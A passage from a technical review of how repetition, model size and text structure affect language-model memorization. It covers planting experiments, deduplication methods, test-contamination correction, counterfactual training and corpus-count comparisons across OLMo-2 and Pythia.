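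Planting also works outside language. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026), Yang, Sehgal and Bayati inserted rainfall records into the training data of models that forecast time series. In the two models that learned fastest, exact copies were undetectable after one exposure but became detectable after about 8 to 10. In a slower model, they became detectable after 80, and another model showed no sign of them after 320. In the Chronos family, eight of ten planted records stood out after 20 exposures in a model with 709 million parameters, and four of ten did in one with 46 million.

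The thresholds would probably be higher in ordinary pretraining, because here the planted copies made up 19% of the data, the models were trained on it for ten passes, and there was no later training to overwrite what they had learned.

### New wording as a test for repetition

Enlarging a model and repeating its training data can produce almost the same recall of trained items but differ in what else the model learns. The best illustration so far is a page-retrieval experiment by Xu and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models of five sizes to answer a search query with a two-token code that identifies one web page. Every model first learned the task on other pages, then trained on a random set of 32 million pages, with two queries per page and two exposures to each query-page pair. In further runs, the smallest model trained on the same pairs 4, 8 or 16 times.

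The team tested the models on pairs from the training set and on 4,000 withheld queries, all for pages in that set. The score is the share of queries for which the model ranked the right page first.

| Parameters | Exposures per pair | Trained pairs | New queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2 | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 0.6 billion | 16 | 67.4% | 14.5% |
| 14 billion | 2 | 64.3% | 22.1% |

With repetition, the small model scored higher on the trained pairs than a model with more than 20 times as many parameters, while using about a quarter of the computation. The same repetition lowered its accuracy on new queries almost to the 13.7% it had scored before training on any of these pages. Increasing model size raised accuracy on both the trained pairs and the new queries. With 4,000 queries, the standard error of each score is about 0.6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain these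 results.

An auditor could run two similar tests on a document, one that prompts the model with the document's exact words and one that asks about its contents in new words. Strong recall of the wording but weak answers about the contents would suggest that the document was repeated in training, while strong results on both would suggest that the model's size explains the recall.

Other planting experiments give this idea some support. In *Hubble*, some questions from the WinoGrande reasoning test appeared in training in multiple-choice form. When the team asked the same questions in fill-in-the-blank form, accuracy fell as the number of training copies rose.

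In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on documents about invented events and tested them with questions about those events. Training on short structured lists of the facts improved the answers least, even though the lists were the smallest dataset and so were repeated most often, while more varied documents worked better. When invented text made up half or all of the training data, the models learned to recite it and showed no period of more general learning.

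Varied repetition is a serious problem for the proposed test because its effect can look like an effect of model size. Xu and colleagues gave some pages 16 training samples each, either two queries repeated eight times or 16 different queries used once. Accuracy on new queries for those pages was 18.6% with the repeated queries and 30.6% with the different ones. Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model was also more accurate on questions that gave only a person's name when it had trained on many rewordings of a biography rather than many exact copies. A news story that hundreds of sites have rewritten could therefore pass both of the auditor's tests in a fairly small model.

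A large model may also answer questions about a document it did not train on because it is better at the task, so the auditor would need a baseline for each model, such as its accuracy on similar documents from outside the corpus. The test also fails if the model cannot do the task at all. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, models of every size solved almost none of them, however many copies of the originals they had trained on, because the models were too small to solve competition problems without having memorized the answers.

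The page-retrieval result also comes from one model family and a task with two-token answers, and nobody has shown that the same pattern can distinguish the effects of repetition from those of size for ordinary prose. For now, if a model fails on new wording, that is reasonable supporting evidence that it memorized exact copies, but success is not evidence for size over varied exposure.

### Planted test questions as a correction

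Planting text can also show how well a model would have scored on a test if the questions had not been in its training data. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers insert some test questions into the training data a known number of times. Developers can then see how the model behaves on questions it has trained on, and use this to estimate how likely it is to have trained on the others.

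Let m be the estimated probability that a question was in the training data, g the estimated chance that the model would have answered it correctly otherwise, and y the observed result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Then

corrected score = average over all questions of [m × g + (1 − m) × y]

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly, with m = 0.9 and g = 0.4. The question counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 of a correct answer. The team calculated m by adjusting a membership score to fit the planted questions, and estimated g from a different language model's confidence in the right answer.

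They tried this on Hubble, where the standard model gives the true score. Each simulated test had 500 questions from MMLU, 30% of them planted. With 64 or 256 copies of each planted question, the uncorrected score was off by 13.1 percentage points, and the correction reduced the error to 1.8. With one copy, the uncorrected error was 1.8 points, and the correction increased it slightly.

Results were worse when the planted questions were the hardest ones. The same correction then reduced the error from 29.2 points to 15.4. Leaving out the questions the model had probably trained on does not solve this, because the remaining test is too easy.

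A simpler version that uses only the membership score required ten planted questions. Planted Wikipedia passages worked about as well as questions from the test, so an auditor could use one set of planted texts to check several tests. But the simulation covered only exact copies, and real test questions often appear in a corpus in altered form.

### The cost of controlling exposure

Planting experiments give up scale and realism in exchange for control. Hubble's largest model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Model size and corpus size had opposite effects on recall in Hubble, so it is unclear how many copies a much larger model trained on a much larger corpus would need to recall a passage.

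The planted texts are also presented more consistently than ordinary ones. Hubble's copies were whole and identical, with markers at both ends, and the training software never split them across two sequences, though it does split ordinary documents. This may make them easier to recall than a quotation in the middle of a web page. Using invented documents avoids the problem that the model may already know the contents, and the models that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested could complete almost none of the invented documents before training. But another language model wrote those documents, and its style may be easier to predict than a person's.

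Hubble took about 200,000 A100 GPU-hours. Putting many texts with different copy counts into one run saves money but relies on the texts not interfering with one another. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided that assumption by training a separate model for each number of copies, which is partly why their largest model had only 344 million parameters.

Planting texts costs much less if a developer adds them to the training data of a model it was going to train anyway. Wei and colleagues point to Apertus, an open model whose developers inserted canaries to study memorization and meet European requirements. An outside auditor cannot do this afterward, because the texts have to be in the corpus before training starts.

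## Deduplication experiments

Planting experiments add copies of a text and measure how much recall rises. Deduplication experiments remove copies that a corpus already contains and measure how much recall falls. Researchers train two models of the same size, one on the original corpus and one on the cleaned version, and compare

f(N, E before cleaning, S) − f(N, E after cleaning, S)

Model size (N) and structure (S) are the same in both terms, so a fall in recall should come from lower exposure (E). Any remaining recall must come from structure, from the model's capacity to retain a text after few exposures, or from copies that deduplication missed. Real experiments don't isolate exposure as well as the formula does, because deduplication also changes the rest of the corpus and sometimes the number of training passes.

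### How duplicates are found

The simplest deduplication method computes a short code, called a hash, from the text of each document and discards any document whose hash has already come up. Two pages that differ only in a date have different hashes, so both remain. C4, a large public collection of web pages, was deduplicated more finely, by hashing every paragraph. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 61-word passage about wedding design still occurred 61,036 times in C4.

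To find passages repeated across documents, Lee and colleagues joined the whole corpus into one long string and sorted every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Repeats end up side by side ("ana" next to "anana"), so a program only has to compare neighbours. When two documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens, the team deleted the run from one of them. About 7% of the tokens in C4 belonged to such a run.

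Neither method catches a page that differs from another by a few words here and there. For these near-duplicates the team used MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping five-token sequences and estimates

s = distinct sequences found in both documents ÷ distinct sequences found in either

With the team's settings, the chance that the program flags a pair as a possible match is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

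The probability of flagging a pair is 99% at s = 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and 0.04% at 0.5. The program treats the documents in a flagged pair as duplicates only if the pair also passes a stricter comparison.

Light editing can hide a duplicate from both of the team's methods. If one token in every 25 is changed, each change alters five of the five-token sequences, so 20 of every 25 survive and the similarity s falls to 20/30, or 0.67. The program would flag that pair only about 13% of the time. A search for repeated passages would find nothing, because no run of 50 tokens is left unchanged. Yet *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* found that copies with a few changed tokens raised recall almost as much as exact ones.

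The loosest definition of a duplicate is a text with the same meaning in different words. To find these, researchers use a separate model to turn each text into a vector, look for vectors that point in similar directions, and have a person or a language model judge the closest pairs. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model family with a public corpus, contains at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for about 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the CodeForces programming contests. These figures are lower bounds because the search covered only 1% of the main training data, plus the fine-tuning data.

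### Recall after the copies are gone

Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4 and generated 100,000 unprompted samples from each model. They counted a generated token as copied if it was part of a 50-token sequence that appears word for word in the training data.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
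| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one pass through the training data, deduplication had reduced copying by a factor of 10 to 14. The models were the same size, so size alone cannot explain how much the model trained on the original data copied.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured how often language models generated individual training texts. The models generated a 100-character sequence with ten copies in the corpus about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy. The relationship held, with some variation, for models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

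The 1,000-fold difference in output between ten-copy and one-copy sequences does not show how much removing nine of a text's ten copies would reduce its generation, because the two groups contain different texts. Scaling studies have the same weakness. Another of the team's results suggests that the true effect of exposure is smaller. If ten times the copies means 1,000 times the output, then doubling the copies should multiply the output by about eight. In the 117-million-parameter model, doubling the number of passes, which also doubles exposure, multiplied the output by only about three. Part of the difference may arise because heavily copied texts are easier to predict. An extra pass also repeats the rest of the corpus, so the text's share of training stays the same, and the dilution results in *Hubble* suggest that this share matters.

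Kandpal and colleagues also tested deduplication directly. From a million samples, they recovered 1,427,212 different 400-character training sequences from a model trained on C4 and 68,090 from one trained on C4 without repeated passages, a 20-fold reduction. This is less independent support for Lee and colleagues than it appears, because Kandpal and colleagues used the same two models, borrowed from Lee and colleagues, and measured them in a different way.

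Carlini and colleagues tested the same family of models, but prompted them with training text and sorted the results by how many copies of each sequence the original C4 contained. Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies, removing repeated passages from the training data lowered the share that the model could complete from 3.6% to 1.2%. It made no difference for sequences with more than about 100 copies.

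That seems surprising, since the most repeated texts had the most copies to remove. Carlini and colleagues suspect that deduplication missed some copies, such as near-duplicates. Structure may also contribute, but the experiment had no control model to separate the two effects.

Deduplication is better at preventing a model from copying training text than at hiding the text it still copies. Kandpal and colleagues tested whether they could tell training sequences from new ones in the text each model generated. Their best test, which compared the model's predictions with those of a different model, had an AUC of 0.88 for the original model and 0.87 for the model trained on deduplicated data. The few training texts that the second model still produced may have been unusual in some way that made them easy to spot.

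### Why deduplicated Pythia models still recall so much

EleutherAI trained each size of Pythia twice, once on the Pile and once on a deduplicated version. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues prompted four of these models with short snippets of Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from each. They then searched each model's training data for passages of at least 50 tokens that matched its output.

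| Model | Copied share of output | Different 50-token sequences recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |

On one measure, the deduplicated models copied slightly more. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) ran an extraction test with 32-token prompts and continuations and found that the deduplicated models recalled only slightly less. The tenfold reduction that Lee and colleagues saw did not appear on either measure.

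One possible reason is that the developers kept the length of training fixed. According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), deduplication shrank the Pile from 300 billion tokens to 207 billion, but every model trained for the same 143,000 steps. The models trained on deduplicated data therefore made about 1.45 passes over it (300 ÷ 207). A document with ten copies went from ten exposures to one or two, while a document that was already unique went from one exposure to an average of 1.45. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the extra half-pass offset the benefit of deduplication.

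The extra exposure probably explains only a small part of the result. When Lee and colleagues gave their near-duplicate-free model a whole second pass, copying rose by 40%, far too little to cancel a tenfold reduction. Nasr and colleagues instead attribute the result to coarse deduplication, which fits the evidence better. EleutherAI used MinHash to compare whole documents, so programs that share only a licence at the top count as different documents and all stay in the corpus. Many of C4's web pages are generated from templates, so removing near-duplicate pages may have eliminated more of the repetition in that corpus.

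Direct evidence shows that many copies survived deduplication. Prashanth and colleagues studied the deduplicated Pythia models, and most of the sequences these models recalled still had at least six copies. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* uses the same cutoff and counts copies of each 32-token continuation in the deduplicated Pile. An auditor who took "deduplicated" to mean one copy per text would attribute to capacity a great deal of memorization that came from ordinary repetition.

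### Near-duplicates in a cleaned corpus

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how much near-duplicates left in the training data can mislead an audit. They used news articles, which many sites republish with small changes. For each of 200 passages, they trained models on all four combinations of including or excluding the passage and including or excluding its near-duplicates. This design separates the effect of the exact passage from the effect of its near-duplicates.

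The team set up a membership test in the usual way, using models trained on neither the tested passage nor anything close to it, and chose a threshold that would wrongly flag 1% of absent passages. They then applied the test to Pythia 2.8B models fine-tuned on near-duplicates of the passage but not on the passage itself, and it wrongly flagged the passage 99.7% of the time. This problem did not occur for passages without near-duplicates.

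Removing every family of passages with a MinHash similarity of at least 0.8 and fine-tuning the models again barely helped. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the test still wrongly flagged 92% of passages whose closest relative had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, and 99% of those whose closest relative was between 0.7 and 0.8. Those relatives were too different for the filter to remove, but similar enough for the model to learn much of the passage from them. These models were fine-tuned on a small set of news passages, so the effect is probably weaker in a model trained on trillions of other tokens.

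Paraphrases had much less effect than near-duplicates. Replacing the near-duplicates with paraphrases that shared almost no five-word sequences with the passage reduced false alarms to 10%, compared with the expected 5%. Paraphrases mattered more in another experiment that used several passes over the data, but for one or two exposures, recall of a text's wording seems to depend mostly on texts that share that wording.

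Meaning-level duplicates are a bigger problem for tests of ability. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on altered versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, raised its accuracy on those questions from 66% to about 86%. Its accuracy rose just as much on the other half, for which it had seen no altered versions in training. The model had apparently learned how to handle that kind of question rather than just recalling particular ones. Exact copies of MBPP problems had a narrower effect, raising accuracy from 46% to 63% on the copied problems but only to 49% on the rest. Comparing questions that have duplicates with similar questions that don't can therefore help an auditor distinguish recall from a general gain in skill.

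Adding an exact copy of a text still has a measurable effect when the training data already contains several. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues kept eight exact copies of a Wikipedia passage in the data used to fine-tune GPT-2 and varied only whether a ninth was present. They could tell the two cases apart with an AUC of about 0.87. The ninth copy lowered the loss fairly evenly across the part of the passage they scored, so the signal did not come from a few distinctive words.

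The dose-response curve was still rising at eight copies, which is encouraging for estimating exposure from recall. But the researchers knew that there were eight other copies and trained comparison models with the same eight. An outside auditor usually doesn't know how many copies there were or how many near-duplicates to include in the comparison models. In the news experiment, the false alarm rate returned to roughly the intended 5% only when the comparison models included at least four of a passage's eight near-duplicates.

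### Repeated passes over clean data

Training for many passes can expose a model to each text many times even if the corpus is perfectly deduplicated, and developers with little data have a good reason to do so. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), 146-million-parameter models trained on 100 million tokens of C4 predicted held-out text best with 59 passes, both with and without further deduplication. A developer who followed that result could truthfully say that the corpus had no duplicates, although the model had processed every document 59 times.

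Larger models tend to reach diminishing returns from repeated data sooner. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, repeated a fixed set of 100 million tokens of mathematical and scientific text, mixed with general web text. A 50-million-parameter model predicted new text of the same kind better after 16 passes than after eight. A 520-million-parameter model did better after eight passes than after 16 in all 12 paired comparisons, despite half the training, and did worse after four than after eight. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) similarly reports that the harm from repetition rises faster than the number of repeats, and more steeply for larger models and smaller datasets.

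These studies measured general performance, not recall, so they don't show how much of the repeated text the models could reproduce. But they show that the number of passes a sensible developer would choose depends on the size of the model and the amount of data, so an auditor cannot assume that a model was trained with only one pass over its data.

### When repetition harms the model

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) showed that repeating a small fraction of the training data can make a model worse at predicting text it has not processed. The harm was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. The paper expressed it as a loss of effective size, meaning that the model performed like one with fewer parameters.

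Kandpal and colleagues summarize the 2022 paper's explanation in terms of model capacity. A tiny repeated set takes little capacity to memorize. A very large set, repeated only a few times, is too big to memorize, and the model still learns something new from it. A set between these sizes is small enough to memorize but large enough to take up a significant share of the model's capacity.

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a more modern version with models of 34 million to 344 million parameters. Nine-tenths of the training tokens came from unrepeated documents. The rest came from a smaller pool of repeated documents, which the team shrank as they increased the number of repeats to keep the total amount of training constant. The worst case was about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times for the smallest model and about 4.5 million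 tokens repeated 155 times for the largest.

At that point, the 344-million-parameter model predicted new text only as well as a model trained without repetition on 67% of the computation. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, the wasted computation would have been closer to 10%, the share spent on them. The 67% figure is uncertain because it depends on a curve fitted to six models, but the damage peaked at an intermediate number of repeats at every model size.

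A rough calculation casts some doubt on the idea that the model ran out of storage capacity. Its loss at the worst point was about 3.0, or 4.4 bits per token, so storing 4.5 million tokens in full would take about 20 million bits. That is around 6% of the model's capacity at the 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured after 100 exposures. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same kind of peak in a linear regression with duplicated data points. There, fitting the duplicates too closely distorts predictions for everything else, which could happen well before storage is full.

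An auditor can use this harm as an additional clue, at least in a controlled comparison. If two models of the same size had the same amount of training, and one recalls certain texts better but predicts new text worse, repetition is a likely cause. Greater capacity would normally improve both. An auditor with only one finished model can't make this comparison, and many other development choices could have made that model worse at predicting new text.

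### What "deduplicated" establishes

If recall falls after deduplication while model size and training length stay the same, the removed copies were contributing to recall. The fall is only weak evidence about what causes the recall that remains. A text that the model still reproduces after deduplication may have near-duplicates in the corpus, so an auditor needs to search for them with a looser threshold than the developer used before attributing the recall to capacity. Control texts are still necessary to rule out the text's structure as the cause.

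Repetition may still cause recall even if recall does not fall after deduplication. In the Pythia comparison, much of the repeated text remained in the deduplicated data, so the result does not show that copies hardly matter. A more useful experiment would track individual texts and record how many exact copies and near-duplicates of each one the cleaning removed.

A developer's statement that its data was deduplicated does not show that the model was trained on each text only once. The developer may have removed only identical documents, or only duplicates within each source and not between sources. It may also have repeated material on purpose after deduplication. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) notes that deduplication had become common among developers of large models, but also that OpenAI had given extra weight to high-quality sources when it trained GPT-3. Later stages of training can also bring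 copies back. The data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards good answers, contained exact copies of 70% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic test on which the developers reported the model's results.

Suppose cleaning leaves one copy of a news article and three lightly edited versions, and the developer then trains on the corpus for four passes. The model processes the exact article four times and some version of it 16 times, although the corpus contains no exact duplicates. To estimate exposure, an auditor would need to know what the developer counted as a duplicate, what similarity threshold it used, how often it repeated each source and what data it used in later training.

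## Comparing models that saw the same text a different number of times

Deduplication changes a whole corpus at once, which makes it hard to tell how repetition affected recall of any single passage. An auditor can instead choose one text and compare how well models recall it after processing it different numbers of times. The text's structure is the same for every model, so it should explain little of any difference in recall.

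This comparison works only if the models are alike in everything except their exposure to the text, which is why GPT-2 was an imperfect control for GPT-Neo. Researchers have found several ways to match models more closely, and the methods that give the closest match cost the most.

### Training with and without a text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined memorization as the difference that one document makes to a model's predictions of that document:

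counterfactual memorization = average accuracy of models trained with the document − average accuracy of models trained without it

Accuracy is the share of the document's tokens for which the model's top choice is correct.

Suppose six models train on different random samples of a news archive, and two of the samples include a certain recipe. Those two models predict 78% and 82% of its tokens correctly, while the other four predict 28%, 30%, 31% and 31%. The recipe's score is the difference between the two groups' averages, 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points. For a stock-market notice built from a template, the averages might be 92% for models trained on the notice and 90% for the others, so its score would be 2 points. An extraction test would be more likely to flag the notice than the recipe, although the models could have produced most of the notice without training on it.

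Researchers trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters on each of three collections of news, web pages and Wikipedia articles. Each model trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so roughly 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. The highest-scoring news documents mostly had unusual forms, such as tables, mixed languages or text in capitals. One report in capitals scored 0.65, while an ordinary story about a suspended student scored 0.28 and template notices about stock options scored about 0.04. The hardest documents also scored low, because even the models that had trained on them could not predict them.

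Each model made 60 passes over its sample, so these scores compare zero exposures to a document with 60. The team used hundreds of models because chance differences between training runs can hide the effect of one document. Rankings from separate groups of models began to agree closely at about 96 models per group. *TRAP* (2026) shows that estimates from a single pair of models are right on average but noisy.

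Documents with more near-duplicates tend to have lower counterfactual memorization scores. Among about 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. If an article has ten near-duplicates in the collection, only about 6% (0.75¹⁰) of the models trained without the article were also trained without any of the ten. The "without" group has therefore learned much of the wording too. A low score means that this one document made little difference, but the model may still recall the text perfectly because it was repeated. To measure the effect of the repetition, a researcher has to withhold the document and all its near-duplicates together.

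The same 400 models can also show when one document helps a model predict another. Training on a wire story about Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on that story by about 17 percentage points and on a nearly identical version from another website by 12.

### Replaying a training run with a few documents changed

Training hundreds of full-size language models for an audit is too expensive. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) needed only one new training run. The Allen Institute for AI had released enough detail about its 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for them to reconstruct the order of the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining. They repeated that stage but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents they chose, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. They then compared the resulting model with the institute's,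 which had been trained on the original tokens.

The documents came in 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which one of each pair to insert. The team then compared the two models:

effect = fall in loss on the inserted document − fall in loss on its partner

For 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once, the average effect was 0.0221 nats per token, where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. An effect of this size makes the correct token about 2% more probable on average. The inserted document improved more than its partner in 85% of the pairs.

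Even arXiv papers that the team never inserted became easier to predict, by 0.042 nats per token, probably because the new model had trained on so many other arXiv papers. Inserting a paper added only 0.023 nats per token to that improvement. An auditor who compared the two models on a disputed paper, without a similar uninserted paper as a control, would overestimate the effect of training on it almost threefold.

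The team inserted some arXiv papers more than once. In the table, a paper counts as detected if a test based on the two models flagged it at a threshold that would wrongly flag 1% of held-out papers.

| Copies | Effect, in nats per token | Papers detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.726 at 32 copies. The detection rates are less precise because each count above one had only about 100 pairs. Still, for one model and one kind of text, the results form a clean dose-response curve, with model size, structure and nearly all the other training data held fixed.

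### Estimating the effect from training order

A developer that saves checkpoints during training makes a still cheaper comparison possible, between a model before and after it processed a text. The difficulty is that the model also improves at predicting text in general between the two checkpoints. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues correct for this with a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

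effect = fall in loss on the trained texts − fall in loss on held-out texts over the same period

Suppose the average loss on a group of texts falls from 2.60 just before training on them to 2.50 at a later checkpoint. If the loss on held-out texts falls from 2.65 to 2.58 over the same period, general improvement explains 0.07 of the 0.10 drop, and training on the group explains the other 0.03. The two groups don't have to be equally easy, but this calculation assumes that they would have improved by the same amount without the training. That is plausible for large random groups and much less so for a single text, which is why the method gives only group averages.

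The team applied the method to the deduplicated Pythia models, using 14,300 training sequences, 2,000 held-out sequences and checkpoints from the first pass over the data. Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and it did not last at all in the 70-million-parameter model. Memorization in the 410-million-parameter model also predicted how memorization changed over the course of training in the 12-billion-parameter model.

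Lesci and colleagues found that the model memorized best the texts it processed last in the first pass. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, had concluded that training order makes little difference, because the sequences memorized word for word were spread through training roughly as expected by chance. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the findings differ because the two studies used different measures and statistics.

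Banaei and colleagues found that the timing of a document in training can have two effects that cancel. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, towards the end of training. A document inserted early therefore made a larger immediate difference, 0.084 nats per token compared with 0.022 for a late one. But only 21% of the early effect survived to the end of training, compared with 82% of the late one, which left about 0.018 nats per token in both cases. An auditor with only the finished model would see no effect of timing, although the model had lost most of what it learned from the early document. The two effects would not cancel with a different learning-rate schedule.

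### One sentence in two corpora

An outside auditor usually cannot train models, but can compare two existing ones whose corpora contain the same text a different number of times. Public corpus indexes have made this practical. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index built on the same kind of sorted list that Lee and colleagues used to find repeated passages in C4. The index can count the exact occurrences of a phrase in about 20 milliseconds without a GPU, and the paper's indexes cover 5 trillion tokens in total.

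Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used two of these indexes, one for the main OLMo-2 corpus and one for the Pile, on which the standard Pythia models trained. The counts are lower bounds on exposure because the search misses copies with a curly quotation mark or a different line break, and the OLMo index leaves out the last stage of training. A faulty query can also return zero, so Nik Khah began each batch by searching for "It is a truth universally acknowledged", which is certainly in both corpora. Long passages are especially easy to miss. A 140-word paragraph from a well-known novel typically returned no matches, so Nik Khah used sentences of 10 to 16 words.

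The main sample contained 747 sentences from the middle of six novels, including *Moby Dick*, *Dracula* and *Pride and Prejudice*. Their counts in the two corpora were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.15. One sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in the OLMo corpus and ten times in the Pile, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared five times and 14 times. For each sentence, Nik Khah calculated

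loss difference = loss in OLMo-2 − loss in Pythia

exposure difference = log(OLMo copies + 1) − log(Pile copies + 1)

If exposure helps, the loss difference should fall as the exposure difference rises, which would give a negative correlation.

Model families can also differ in how well they handle a particular author. If OLMo-2 were better at Melville's prose, and its corpus also happened to contain more copies of *Moby Dick*, the correlation would look like an effect of exposure. Nik Khah therefore subtracted each book's average from both differences, so that each sentence was compared only with others from the same novel.

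| Models compared | Correlation within books | Correlation between books |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B | −0.084 | −0.94 |
| OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 12B | −0.065 | −0.49 |

The within-book correlation of about −0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference. Random shuffling within books produced a correlation at least this strong 1.6% of the time for the smaller pair and 6.7% of the time for the larger pair. The effect of exposure is therefore reasonably well supported in the smaller pair but uncertain in the larger one.

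The between-book correlations are much larger, but each is calculated from only six points. Nik Khah tentatively attributes them to differences in how the families handle each author, since memorization should get stronger with size and this correlation got weaker. The evidence for that is thin, because the uncertainty in the change is wide enough to include a substantial increase or decrease, and Nik Khah ran the larger pair with parameters rounded to 8 bits, which may have added noise. But the arXiv papers became easier to predict without being inserted, so other training data can shift a model's loss on a whole kind of text.

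The faint within-book correlation is also weaker evidence against an effect of exposure than it looks. Counts varied mostly between books, so exposure varied less in the within-book test. Nik Khah also found that most copies in the OLMo corpus were of whole books, so two sentences from the middle of the same novel should have had similar true exposure. Part of the difference in their counts may come from punctuation and line breaks. Such counting errors pull a correlation towards zero.

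The length of the text also affects how easily memorization can be detected. For papers inserted once, the test used by Banaei and colleagues had an AUC of 0.587 when it scored only the first 16 tokens and 0.726 when it scored the first 4,096. A small effect on each token is much easier to see in a long document than in a single sentence, so the faint correlation is compatible with the steady rise from one to 32 copies in the replayed OLMo run.

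### Fame and high copy counts

Nik Khah also ran an ordinary membership test, which uses one model's loss to separate sentences in the corpus from altered versions that don't appear there. For the mid-book sentences, OLMo-2 1B had an AUC of 0.66 at 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 at 10 to 99 and 0.57 at 100 to 999. These differences are within the margin of error, so they don't show that more copies made detection easier. For twelve famous lines, with a median of 1,192 copies in the OLMo corpus, the AUC was 0.83.

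This does not establish a threshold at about 1,000 copies, because the lines that occur so often, such as the openings of novels and passages from the Gettysburg Address, are famous in both corpora. The ratio of OLMo copies to Pile copies varied about 27-fold among mid-book sentences but only sixfold among the famous lines, all of which were more common in the OLMo corpus. Nik Khah therefore could not find famous lines that one model family had processed often and the other rarely.

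Nik Khah concludes that evidence from loss is either weak or confounded by how famous the text is. When a line appears an ordinary number of times, the corpora differ enough for a fair comparison, but the effect on loss is small. Above about 1,000 copies the effect is large, but people also quote, adapt and discuss the line so widely that a model has other ways to learn it.

This is a good argument against using a model's loss on well-known text to infer how often the model saw it. It doesn't show that a text must be famous for repetition to leave a strong trace. In *Hubble*, where the copy counts were random, 64 copies were enough to make passages from unpopular books almost perfectly detectable. It is also uncertain where the threshold lies, because there are only twelve famous lines and they are different sentences from the mid-book ones.

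### Faults in control texts

Nearly every altered sentence in Nik Khah's membership test differed from the original by one word. For example, Jane Austen's "quite a week" became "rather a week". A search confirmed that the altered version did not occur in the OLMo corpus. This looks like an ideal control because the author, subject and length stay the same.

The models nonetheless preferred the original in at least 92% of pairs. Loss was typically about 0.4 nats per token higher on the altered version, so the original's tokens were about 1.5 times as probable on average. If memory caused this gap, the gap should have been larger for sentences with more copies, but it was the same, within the margin of error, for sentences that appeared once and those that appeared 100 times. The models probably preferred the original because Austen's word fits the sentence better than its replacement. A test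 for identifying the original in each pair would have an AUC above 0.9 on this material and would mostly measure good word choice.

Changing the controls can also raise a score, even when the tested texts stay the same. OLMo-2 1B separated the twelve famous lines from edited versions with an AUC of 0.83, and from newly written modern sentences with an AUC of 0.94. The new sentences had a plainer style and shared no wording with the originals, and either difference could explain the increase. The margins of error overlap, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

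A count of zero also does not guarantee that a control sentence was absent from the training data. Thirteen of the controls were sentences taken unaltered from the novels, but the index found no match for them. OLMo-2 1B predicted them better than the sentences that did match, with a median loss of 3.64 compared with 4.23. The novels are in the corpus, so the model was probably trained on these sentences in a slightly different format.

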